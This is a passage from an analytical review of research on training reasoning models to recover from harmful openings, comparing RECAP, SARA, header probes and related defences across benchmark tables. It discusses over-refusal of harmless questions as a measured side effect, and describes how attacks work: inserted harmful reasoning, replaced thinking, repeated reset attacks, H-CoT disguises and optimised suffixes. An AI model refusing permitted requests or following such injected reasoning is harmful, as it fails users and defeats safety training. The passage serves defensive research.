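Peng and colleagues chose to add prefixes to 50% of harmful requests as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. A ratio of 75% gave better protection against jailbreaks. Raising it to 100% lowered both jailbreak scores, but the model was still slightly safer than the one trained at 50%. It also helped less often with harmless requests. At 25%, prefixes improved safety against inserted openings but not against jailbreaks, although the paper describes all the ratios as improving both.

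They attribute the drop at 100% to the model relying on the prefixes and never learning to start safe reasoning by itself. This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. On plain StrongREJECT requests with no prefix inserted, the model scored 98.7% at both 50% and 100%, so it could start safely when a request was openly harmful. The score did fall on disguised requests, which might be a harder test of this ability.

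Another possible cause is that training rewarded the model for helping whenever it began its own thinking, because at 100%, every prompt without a prefix was harmless. That should also have made it more helpful on XSTest, but its score there fell.

Longer prefixes improved safety up to 500 words. At 700, the WildJailbreak score fell by about three points and the Fortress score rose by about three, so resistance to jailbreaks was no worse on average. Helpfulness again declined more clearly, by more than four points on both tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on the inserted reasoning at this length, but that would hardly explain why it refuses harmless requests when there is no inserted reasoning.

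A simpler possibility is that more or longer prefixes gave the model more practice at refusing, because all the prefixes in these experiments called for a return to refusal. The full method also includes fearful prefixes, which might offset this, but none of these experiments used them, so their contribution is unknown.

Small differences in the table may be noise. If the experiments on the share of prompts also used 500-word prefixes, the 50% row and the 500-word row describe the same training. Their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.5 points, which is more than the drop in score from 500 to 700 words.

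### Safe prefixes are worse than none

Peng and colleagues tested whether any prefix would help, simply by making the training data more varied. They started the 8B model from safe reasoning about harmful requests, taken from STAR-1. For comparison, they used unsafe reasoning by DeepSeek's 1.5B model about the same requests.

| Prefixes in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, harmful openings | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
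|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.6 |
| None | 97.4 | 82.4 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 92.0 |
| Safe | 71.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 | 65.9 | 96.6 |

The differences are far too large to be noise, so the type of prefix matters. Peng and colleagues argue that after a safe prefix, the model can earn the reward by simply continuing, so it gets no practice in judging requests or abandoning harmful reasoning.

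The formula for the advantage supports this account. If all 16 continuations of a safe prefix are safe, the group produces no update, and DAPO replaces it with another prompt. Many of the replacements will be harmless requests, where the model is rewarded for helping. That could explain why this model was the least safe of the three but the most helpful on XSTest.

Good prefixes can also help training. Setlur and colleagues trained models by having them continue from the beginnings of correct solutions to mathematics problems so hard that the original model solved almost none of them in 512 attempts. Without prefixes, the trained models' final accuracy on these problems was more than three times that of the strongest rival method.

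The model's success rate can explain both results. If each continuation earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. A correct start to a very hard problem raises p from near zero. Refusing a plainly harmful request soon becomes easy, so a safe prefix pushes p even closer to 1, while a flawed one lowers p enough that the model can still learn. On this view, a prefix's usefulness depends more on whether it keeps p away from 0 and 1 than on whether its content is good or bad.

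Setlur and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, adding prefixed problems doesn't change which model is best on the original ones. Their proof requires the prefixes to come from correct solutions, so it doesn't cover RECAP. The evidence that RECAP's training carries over to ordinary prompts is experimental. On WildJailbreak, plain DAPO was ahead early in training, but its progress slowed and RECAP overtook it.

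Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-reflection. Using GPT-4o to assess the 14B model's thinking texts on WildJailbreak, they found that the model revised or questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of them after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after plain DAPO. This shows that the thinking changed, but not that the extra reflection made the answers safer.

### Yes-or-no rewards and GRPO

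RECAP kept its advantage when Peng and colleagues repeated the full training of the 8B model with Granite Guardian's yes-or-no verdict as a reward in place of its graded score, and then with GRPO in place of DAPO.

| Test | Yes-or-no reward: no prefixes | Yes-or-no reward: RECAP | GRPO: no prefixes | GRPO: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.8 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 98.1 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful openings | 84.7 | 96.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
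| WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| Fortress | 66.9 | 78.3 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| XSTest | 89.2 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Fortress, harmless | 91.4 | 94.6 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH-500 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

(The paper labels the GRPO baseline "DAPO", so it isn't entirely clear that this baseline also used GRPO.)

The type of reward still matters. RECAP reached 88.8% on WildJailbreak and 86.8% on Fortress with graded scores, but six to nine points less with the yes-or-no reward. Peng and colleagues suggest that graded scores give the model more to learn from. That alone doesn't explain why plain DAPO scored 72.9% on WildJailbreak with either reward and gained only about two points on Fortress from graded scores.

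The difference is probably that flawed prefixes produce more groups in which every answer is harmful. The model learns nothing from these groups with a yes-or-no reward, while a graded reward can still favour the least harmful answer. If so, the small differences between bad answers are more signal than noise. But both methods were less helpful on XSTest with graded rewards, which lowered plain DAPO's score from 89.2% to 78.0%.

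### Safe answers after unsafe thinking

RECAP scores only the final answer, so it rewards a harmful plan when a refusal follows it. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) checked how often something like this happens in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained two models with RECAP on 2,000 different prompts, then inserted harmful openings on StrongREJECT and judged the thinking and the answer separately. They also tested their method SARA, which rewards both the thinking and the answer.

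| Model and training | Thinking recognises the harm and turns away (%) | Safe answers (%) | Thinking and answer agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| 14B, untrained | 32.9 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| 14B, RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 |

In the last column, thinking counts as safe if it explicitly turns away from the harm or if a guard model finds nothing unsafe in it. With RECAP on the 8B model, 29% of responses had thinking and an answer where one was safe and the other unsafe. Since hardly any of the answers were unsafe, nearly all of these responses must have had unsafe thinking followed by a safe answer.

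Rewarding only the answers, as RECAP does, can evidently improve the thinking a great deal, though not reliably. On the 14B model, RECAP more than doubled the share of thinking texts in which the model recognised the harm. Even the 8B model's thinking passed Zhou and colleagues' broader test about 70% of the time, so their conclusion that RECAP leaves the thinking largely unsafe is too strong.

For harmful requests, SARA's reward is

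R = ½ · R_thinking · (1 − k/S) + ½ · R_answer

where R_thinking and R_answer are a guard model's safety scores, S is the number of sentences in the thinking, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and turns away. If that sentence is the fifth of 20, the factor in brackets is 0.8. If there is no such sentence, the factor is 0 and the thinking earns nothing.

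Zhou and colleagues also trained the 8B model on R_thinking alone. With inserted openings, this produced the same share of safe answers as RECAP's reward (99.4%), and the thinking was consistent with the answer in 84.4% of cases, compared with 70.9% under RECAP. But on ordinary harmful prompts, the thinking recognised the harm in only 65.4% of cases, compared with 71.0% under RECAP.

They also trained SARA without flawed prefixes. Adding the prefixes made the models more robust to inserted openings but less safe on ordinary harmful prompts, whereas in Peng and colleagues' experiments, prefixes usually improved safety on both. The two teams used different models, prompts and rewards, so whether prefixes improve safety on ordinary prompts may depend on the rest of the training.

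## October 2025 to August 2026: Which attacks this training protects against

In their paper, last revised in August 2026, Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with plain DAPO on several kinds of attack, some very close to the training prefixes and others with no inserted text. Apart from noise, any difference between the two methods' results should come from the prefixes.

All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. The first four rows measure safety, and the last two measure how often the model helps with harmless requests.

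| Test | 8B: untrained | 8B: DAPO | 8B: RECAP | 14B: untrained | 14B: DAPO | 14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful openings | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
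| Fortress, harmless | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

The paper reports that RECAP improves on DAPO by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. These are relative changes, equivalent to about 10 and 15 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful requests comes from those with inserted openings, because DAPO already answers almost every plain StrongREJECT request safely.

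Ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO accounts for much of the total improvement. On harmful openings, training without flawed prefixes raised the 8B model's score from 45.1% to 79.2%, and adding the prefixes raised it another 19.5 points. On Fortress, the prefixes contributed more than DAPO alone, 18 points compared with 8.

The choice of judge doesn't seem to have favoured RECAP. Human annotators who re-scored 250 responses from each method rated 82.0% of DAPO's and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, within one percentage point of GPT-4o's figures. The three automatic judges each agreed with the human majority at a Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One of those judges, Granite Guardian, also supplied the safety reward in training. If RECAP had only taught the model to score well with Granite Guardian, that judge should have rated more of its responses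 as safe than people did, but both rated 92.8% as safe.

### Openings from other models

The test inserts openings from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, while the training prefixes came from its 7B model. Peng and colleagues present this as a sign that the learned behaviour is robust, but the two models are closely related and their bad reasoning is probably similar. Openings from a different model family make a better test, and RECAP kept its advantage on those too.

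The openings in the test also seem to be shorter than the 500 words used in training. The main test very likely used the same 200-word openings as Peng and colleagues' earlier experiment with swapped openings, because the untrained 8B model scored exactly the same in both (45.05). Length matters because protection faded at longer lengths in Qi's experiments.

One of the smaller experiments suggests that some of the benefit extends to openings longer than the prefixes used in training. On openings that were apparently 200 words long, training the 8B model with 100-word prefixes gave about half the benefit of training with 500-word ones. This is encouraging, but 200 words is still a short stretch of reasoning.

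Zhou and colleagues provide a partly independent check, because they trained their versions of RECAP both with and without flawed prefixes. When tested with an inserted opening, their 14B model gave safe answers 92.7% of the time if trained without prefixes and 99.0% if trained with them. Their 8B model, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3, scored 99.8% without prefixes in training and 99.4% with them. It was already fairly safe before they trained it, and reinforcement learning alone left almost no room for the prefixes to improve it.

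This test was fairly easy because Zhou and colleagues made the training and test openings by the same procedure, using a fixed phrase followed by 100 more tokens. They also trained on a smaller scale, updating only a small set of added parameters and sampling four responses per prompt instead of 16. On ordinary harmful prompts, the prefixes changed RECAP's share of safe answers by at most 0.4 points, but scores were already between 96% and 99%, which left little room for a larger gain.

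### Jailbreaks with no inserted text

WildJailbreak and Fortress change only the user's prompt, and the model writes all of its own thinking. RECAP's advantage on both is large, but smaller than for inserted openings, where it cut unsafe answers by over 90%. On WildJailbreak, unsafe answers fell from 27.1% to 11.3% for the 8B model and from 22.4% to 8.4% for the 14B model, a cut of about 60% for each.

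This is probably the most important result in the paper, since a model could learn to reject inserted text without becoming harder to trick in other ways. It also looks reliable. In the five runs that trained the 8B model without prefixes, using various rewards, prompts and algorithms, WildJailbreak scores ranged from 63% to 73%. Runs with unsafe prefixes scored 79% to 90%, except when the prefixes were very short or appeared on only a quarter of harmful requests.

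Plain DAPO is a weak baseline on Fortress. Supervised fine-tuning on the small STAR-1 dataset scored about ten points higher, at 78.5% with the 8B model and 79.1% with the 14B model. RECAP beat STAR-1 comfortably on the 8B model but by only about one point on the 14B model. However, STAR-1 has serious drawbacks that RECAP avoids. With harmful openings, both STAR-1 models gave safe answers only 59% of the time, and they were less likely to help with harmless requests.

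Peng and colleagues then tried three kinds of jailbreak further from the training data: requests disguised as code, reworded requests, and requests with suffixes optimised by a gradient-based search. RECAP raised the safety scores to between 79 and 88, so roughly one in eight to one in five answers were still unsafe. Code disguises and optimised suffixes had also been the weak points of Qi's recovery examples, and RECAP evidently doesn't fully protect against them either.

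H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful request inside reasoning that looks harmless, was even harder to defend against. When Zhou and colleagues used it on their two RECAP models, only 50% and 56% of the answers were safe, up from 16% for both models before training. They didn't report H-CoT results for RECAP models trained without prefixes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the prefixes. Their own method, SARA, also rewards safe thinking, but it scored only 52% and 56%.

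The choice of training prefixes may explain some of these failures. A model trained on reasoning that LlamaGuard could flag may learn to recover when the reasoning is recognisably harmful, but H-CoT is designed to avoid looking harmful.

### Attacks designed with RECAP in mind

The paper also includes two adaptive attacks, which are meant to get around the model's self-correction. In the first, the attacker replaces the entire thinking text with flawed reasoning and closes it, so the model has to go straight to its answer. The 8B model still answered safely 98.1% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after DAPO. For the 14B model, the figures were 96.5% and 73.5%.

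In the second attack, the attacker inserts a flawed opening and lets the model think and answer. The attacker then tells the model to disregard its thinking and answer and start again, and reinserts the flawed opening. The scores below come from StrongREJECT's 313 requests, so they can be converted into numbers of unsafe answers.

| Times the attacker inserts the opening | DAPO: safe answers (%) | DAPO: unsafe answers | RECAP: safe answers (%) | RECAP: unsafe answers |
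|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2 | 65 | 98.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 93 | 98.1 | 6 |
| 3 | 69.7 | 95 | 97.4 | 8 |

Peng and colleagues write that the decline levels off with more rounds. That is true of DAPO. RECAP's unsafe answers doubled from four to eight, which is too few to establish a trend in either direction, and three rounds is not many for an attacker who can automate the process. (The scores for two rounds are identical, to the second decimal place, to the 8B model's scores when the attacker replaces all of its thinking. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

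Both attacks take account of how RECAP works, but each follows a fixed script and uses the same sort of opening as the main test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences look more robust than they are when researchers test them only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. It recommends testing against attackers who adapt their search to the defence and scale it up. Anyone with a copy of a RECAP model could try thousands of openings and keep the ones that work. The optimised suffixes come closest to that kind of search, and they belong to the group of attacks against which the defence still often failed.

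It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models. The models in RECAP's experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and the two main ones come from DeepSeek-R1, so they had little safety training and much room to improve. When Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt RECAP, it improved jailbreak scores on the DeepSeek 8B model but not on Qwen3-8B. There is good evidence that, in small, weakly protected models, practice with inserted openings carries over to new openings and to many ordinary jailbreaks. There is much less evidence that it helps a large model that has already had extensive safety training, or that it protects against an attacker who keeps searching for an attack that works.

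### How much of the gain comes from reflection

Peng and colleagues attribute RECAP's gains to reflection. Using GPT-4o to detect it, they found reflection in 74.2% of the 14B model's thinking texts on WildJailbreak after RECAP training, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. When harmful openings were inserted, the figures were 83.4% and 59.7%. The WildJailbreak comparison is more informative because there was no inserted text for the model to react to.

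In one of the paper's examples, taken from Fortress, a user asks for links to 3D-printing designs and spells the name of a rifle accessory in unusual characters. The DAPO model deciphers the name and continues working out which links the user wants. The RECAP model gets the name slightly wrong but recognises the rifle, writes "But wait", and decides not to suggest any sites. It changes course only after working out what the user is asking for, so it isn't simply refusing because of the strange characters.

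The researchers also checked where reflection first appears after an inserted opening, by dividing the thinking that the model wrote itself into quarters.

| Part of the model's own thinking | First reflection (%) |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 31.1 |
| Second quarter | 32.1 |
| Third quarter | 24.8 |
| Last quarter | 12.0 |

If the model had learned only to notice where someone else's text ends and its own begins, we would expect most reflections to come immediately. The table is evidence against this explanation, but it is not conclusive. The 14B model's own thinking averaged 203 tokens in this test, so a quarter is about 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. A delayed reaction to the change of text could easily fall in the second quarter.

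The table also shows that more than a third of first reflections came in the second half. In those cases, the model may have continued the harmful reasoning for some time before turning back. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that RECAP models often give safe answers after unsafe thinking.

Reflection can't explain all of RECAP's safe answers. With harmful openings, the 14B model answered safely 98.1% of the time but reflected only 83.4% of the time, so at least 14.7% of its responses were safe even though GPT-4o detected no reflection in them. The same subtraction gives at least 17% on WildJailbreak.

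The attack that replaces all of the thinking is stronger evidence, since the model can't reflect before it answers. Compared with the ordinary inserted opening, it lowered RECAP's scores by only 0.6 points on the 8B model and 1.6 on the 14B model, while DAPO's fell by 9 and 7 points. RECAP's lead over DAPO therefore grew from 19 to 28 points on the 8B model and from 18 to 23 on the 14B model. The model could still have reflected in its answer, but even so, RECAP must have changed how it begins an answer after bad reasoning, as well as how it reasons.

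A finding by Zhou and colleagues may help explain this. They recorded the activations of models without this safety training on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, just before the thinking and again just before the answer. After they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the distance between the centres of the two groups rose from 18.6 units before the thinking to 49.6 before the answer in DeepSeek's Llama 8B model, and from 8.5 to 59.1 in the 14B model. A two-dimensional projection is a crude summary, but it suggests that these models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests more sharply when they are about to answer. RECAP rewards only the answer, so it may have strengthened a check that was already partly there.

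### Over-refusal, mathematics and length

RECAP made the models safer without making them less helpful. After RECAP, the 8B model helped with 91.9% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 78.0% after DAPO. The model had scored 90.4% before training, so most of the gap comes from DAPO lowering the score. The 14B model scored 96.8% with both methods.

The size of the gap on the 8B model also depends on the DAPO baseline, which varied between experiments. In the smaller experiments, which left out the mathematics problems, plain DAPO was about as helpful on XSTest as the untrained model. Something in the full training mix evidently made DAPO over-cautious, and RECAP corrected this, but training with prefixes wouldn't necessarily make a model more helpful with a different mix. The safety gains varied much less between experiments.

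Peng and colleagues average their mathematics results over three random seeds. They count an AIME 2024 problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Model and training | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 81.1 | 91.0 | 71.1 |
| 8B, DAPO | 83.1 | 93.5 | 64.5 |
| 8B, RECAP | 84.3 | 93.5 | 72.2 |
| 14B, untrained | 87.3 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| 14B, DAPO | 89.1 | 97.2 | 85.6 |
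| 14B, RECAP | 89.7 | 97.9 | 85.6 |

RECAP did no measurable harm. Its largest lead over DAPO, nearly eight points on AIME with the 8B model, is between two and three problems out of 30, and DAPO's scores there had a standard deviation of almost four points. The other differences are about one point or less. None of the mathematics problems had prefixes in training, so there is no obvious reason to expect a real improvement, and the researchers don't claim to know a cause.

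According to the paper, RECAP uses about as many tokens as DAPO. This is true on average for the 14B model, but the difference varies by test. On plain StrongREJECT requests, its responses grew from 371 tokens to 554, mainly because the final answers nearly doubled in length. Responses were about 12% longer over the six safety and over-refusal tests together, and 20% shorter on GSM8K. A provider's total costs would change little, since reasoning about hard mathematics uses far more tokens than any refusal.

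### RECAP against backtracking

Peng and colleagues also trained the 8B model with backtracking, the 2024 method in which the model produces a reset token and starts its answer over. Jianfeng Chi worked on both methods, so the team had experience with backtracking.

| Test | DAPO | Backtracking | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.8 | 84.4 | 99.7 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful openings | 79.2 | 67.5 | 98.7 |
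| WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 74.0 | 88.8 |
| Fortress | 68.9 | 78.5 | 86.8 |
| XSTest | 78.0 | 75.0 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 |

With harmful openings, about a third of the answers were unsafe. This is surprisingly high, since backtracking had cut the success rate of inserted openings to 2.6% in the original experiments on a chat model. One likely reason is that the attacker now inserts text into the thinking, and a reset leaves that text in the model's input.

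Backtracking was also at a disadvantage because it uses supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while the other two methods use reinforcement learning. With harmful openings, it did better than all three purely supervised methods in the paper, which scored between 57.5% and 60.4%. The comparison shows that RECAP is the stronger method as a whole, but not that continuing from bad reasoning works better than resetting. To test that, researchers would have to use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to reset, much as Sel and colleagues did with chat models.

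## Late 2025 to 2026: Longer and unfamiliar harmful openings

If recovery training only moves the weak point, an attacker can get past it with a longer opening, or with one unlike those in the training data. Earlier tests hardly covered this, since their openings were mostly no longer than about 200 words. From late 2025, other groups tried much longer openings and new wordings. They placed them at the start of the answer, not in the thinking text, so their results are only indirect evidence about reasoning. (The Self-ReSET team later ran a depth test on thinking text.)

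### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

Well-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so for *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every harmful request in four test sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The team cut each answer off at a chosen length, had another model continue it, and searched the first 50 tokens of the continuation for refusal phrases.

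In models with ordinary safety training, harmful answer openings of only 25 tokens cut refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss. In an experiment described earlier, the 120B version of gpt-oss mostly resisted harmful text in its reasoning. The tests differ in other ways too, but a model that is still reasoning has more room to reconsider than one already writing its answer, so results for answers may not carry over to reasoning.

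The team also tested models trained on Qi's recovery examples, in which the refusal begins within the first hundred tokens. After 100 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B still refused about 90% of the time. After 500, it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The paper reports a refusal rate of roughly 40% for recovery-trained models at this depth.

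Zhang and colleagues call this an arms race in which refusals collapse once the attacker writes a longer opening than the training covered. "Collapse" is too strong for Gemma, which kept more than half of its protection at five times the training length. But a 50% refusal rate is a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying.

The scoring may also understate recovery, because it would count a model as failing if it turned to safe advice without a stock phrase or refused after 60 tokens. This probably affects the level of the curve more than its downward slope.

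Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100-token openings and between 0% and 15% of the time after much longer ones. The paper describes the model as deeply aligned but doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on recovery examples, so these results are weak evidence about that kind of training.

Recovery training was also easy to undo. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Recovery training made safety deeper, but not deep in the sense Qi and colleagues meant, because it still faded as harmful openings got longer and mostly disappeared after a little unrelated training.

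### A signal that survives in the model

A few special tokens, called the assistant header, mark the start of a chat model's turn. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse directly after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

Their first remedy uses this. Every 100 tokens or so, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the software shows the refusal and stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues its answer.

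The second remedy uses a linear classifier, or probe, to label the answer harmful or harmless from the model's internal activations at the inserted header. The model doesn't have to write anything. The table compares both remedies with recovery examples and with asking the model whether its answer so far is harmful.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens, range over four test sets (%) | Refusals or false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions (%) |
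|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0–1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model about its answer | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Inserting the header again | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
| Probe at the header | 99.7–100.0 | 0.4 |

(The last three rows count only false alarms from the added check. The model's own refusals would come on top.)

The probe stayed near 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harm that remains intact at any depth. The header experiment supports this well, because it involved no training and the refusals came from the model itself.

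The probe's near-perfect score is weaker support. The team trained it on 11,000 harmful texts from a jailbroken GPT model, which apparently also wrote the test openings, so the probe may partly be detecting that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because when jailbreak prompts led Gemma to write harmful answers in its own words, only 2% of the attacks got past the probe.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. On DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the probe worked almost perfectly, but inserting the header again was less effective. Its activations apparently encode that the text is harmful, but the model still doesn't refuse. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they compared reasoning models' activations before the thinking with those before the answer.

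If this is right, recovery training mainly has to teach models to act on what they already detect, which would help explain why so few examples can be enough.

Neither remedy replaces training for open-weight models, since anyone who runs such a model can leave out the check. Zhang and colleagues also found the simple question ineffective for reasoning models, which need to write at length before they give a useful verdict.

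### Why the training signal might weaken at later tokens

Qi and colleagues blamed shallow safety on a lack of training examples that recover from harmful openings. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, blame the way language models learn. Training minimises a sum over the positions t of an answer y to a request x:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y before t)

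They measure the training signal at each position by the size of the gradient of log P(yₜ | x, y before t), which determines how strongly that token changes the model's parameters. They give two reasons why the signal should shrink at later positions. First, a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes the signal as it passes back through the model. Second, an early token influences every later prediction, so parameters that affect early positions receive updates from more terms of the sum than parameters that affect the end of the answer.

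The argument is plausible, but none of the paper's figures plots the gradient against position. A simpler cause would produce the same pattern. Once a model has started to refuse, it has little left to learn about finishing the refusal, so the gradient is small at later words. The gradient of −log P with respect to the correct token's score, or logit, is P − 1, where P is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.90. By the tenth word, the probability may already be 0.98, which reduces the magnitude to 0.02.

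If later positions were hard to train, it should be hard to teach a model to refuse after 80 harmful tokens. Qi's team taught this with a small dataset and about 160 updates, which suggests that missing data was the larger problem. The weakening signal could still help explain why protection fades beyond the lengths used in training.

### Finding undertrained positions

To find where safety training stopped short, Bach and colleagues compare the safety-trained model with its base model. They call a token "base-favoured" if the base model gives it a higher probability:

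Bₜ = { v : π_base(v | x, y before t) > π_aligned(v | x, y before t) }

In practice, they took the 100 tokens for which the base model's logit exceeded the other model's by the most. They counted about 45 base-favoured tokens at the first few positions of an answer with a harmful opening and 30 in a harmless one. From the fifteenth position onwards, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

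It isn't clear that these tokens mark unfinished training. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. Safety training has made those tokens less likely, which could equally be a sign that it worked. The counts are highest at the start of the answer, where training worked best according to the theory, and the frequencies rose after the team applied its own remedy. The team also compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety.

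Suppressing these tokens still works. In one experiment, the team lowered their logits while Llama-3.1-8B was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of four-token harmful openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But this requires running two models at once, so the team turned it into a training method. The method penalises the logits of base-favoured tokens at each position in 330 harmful request-answer pairs. It also trains the model to imitate a slightly exaggerated version of the original model on 5,000 mathematics problems, which keeps it useful.

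### From a 98% reduction to 44.5% success

The main test gave each model a short affirmative opening and counted how often the answer was harmful, as judged by people.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 48 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 83 |

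The paper's abstract reports reductions of 48% to 98%, which matches the table. Its introduction reports 96% to 98% "across model families", which matches only the results for Llama 2, initially the safest model.

In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instructions, which made them less safe, and then repaired them. Harmful openings succeeded 44.5% of the time after their repair, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% after three rival methods and 47.4% on the model before fine-tuning. The repair roughly restored the model's original safety, which was low. The 44.5% figure is unrelated to the similar one for Qwen-2.5.

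That undamaged figure is almost the same as the 47.5% in the four-token experiment and far from the 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B in the table. The repair test may therefore also have used four-token openings, which would make 44.5% look worse. The repaired models gave harmful answers to at most 1.0% of plain harmful requests. A model that does this well on plain requests but fails almost half the time after a few inserted words still has shallow safety, although the paper describes deep alignment as restored.

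Bach and colleagues compared their method with Qi's recovery examples only on Llama 2, where harmful openings succeeded on two and three of 384 test prompts respectively (0.5% and 0.8%). That difference is too small to justify preferring their more complicated method, and the comparison does not show which method would do better on the three harder models.

None of this tests safety deep into a response. The openings were short, and the plots of the models' predictions stop at about the twentieth token. The theory is about later tokens, but only experiments that reach those tokens, like the ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*, can check it.

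On Qwen-3-8B, training raised the number of responses that discussed safety from 145 to 231 out of 384. After training, 85% of the responses that discussed safety were safe, but so were 82% of those that didn't. These counts suggest that deliberation was not what prevented harm, although Bach and colleagues credit it with doing so. The model became safer whether or not it deliberated, much as RECAP's models often answered safely without any visible reflection.

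### Robustness to jailbreaks without practice on openings

A model that is very hard to jailbreak can still be vulnerable to harmful openings, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) shows. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that many jailbreaks work by suppressing it. The paper's method finds this direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then does the same with the new direction that the model has come to rely on, for ten rounds. The finished model should have several independent ways to refuse.

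After training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across five models. The training included no harmful openings. When Coalson and Hong inserted affirmative openings of 5 to 25 tokens, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, down from 49.6% before training. The success rate was at most 5.5% on three of the models, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B, which had the lowest jailbreak success rate of the five, at 0.5%.

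So robustness to jailbreaks can carry over to inserted text, but in some cases almost none of it does. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on openings. They didn't test the inserted openings on models trained with recovery examples, so their results don't show how much that training would help. All the models they tested were chat models without reasoning training.

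They did test recovery examples against the six jailbreaks. The table also shows how often the models answered harmless questions from a set of 50 in XSTest, which Qi's team had not measured.

| Model | Jailbreak success: ordinary (%) | Jailbreak success: recovery examples (%) | Harmless questions answered: ordinary (%) | Harmless questions answered: recovery examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 | 2.2 | 72 | 30 |
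| Llama3-8B | 10.9 | 2.2 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 | 2.6 | 98 | 40 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 | 39.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 9.0 | 94 | 98 |

On the three smallest models, recovery examples stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the models then refused most of the harmless questions, so some of the apparent safety must be over-caution. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is more encouraging, since the model's jailbreak rate fell by two thirds with no loss of helpfulness.

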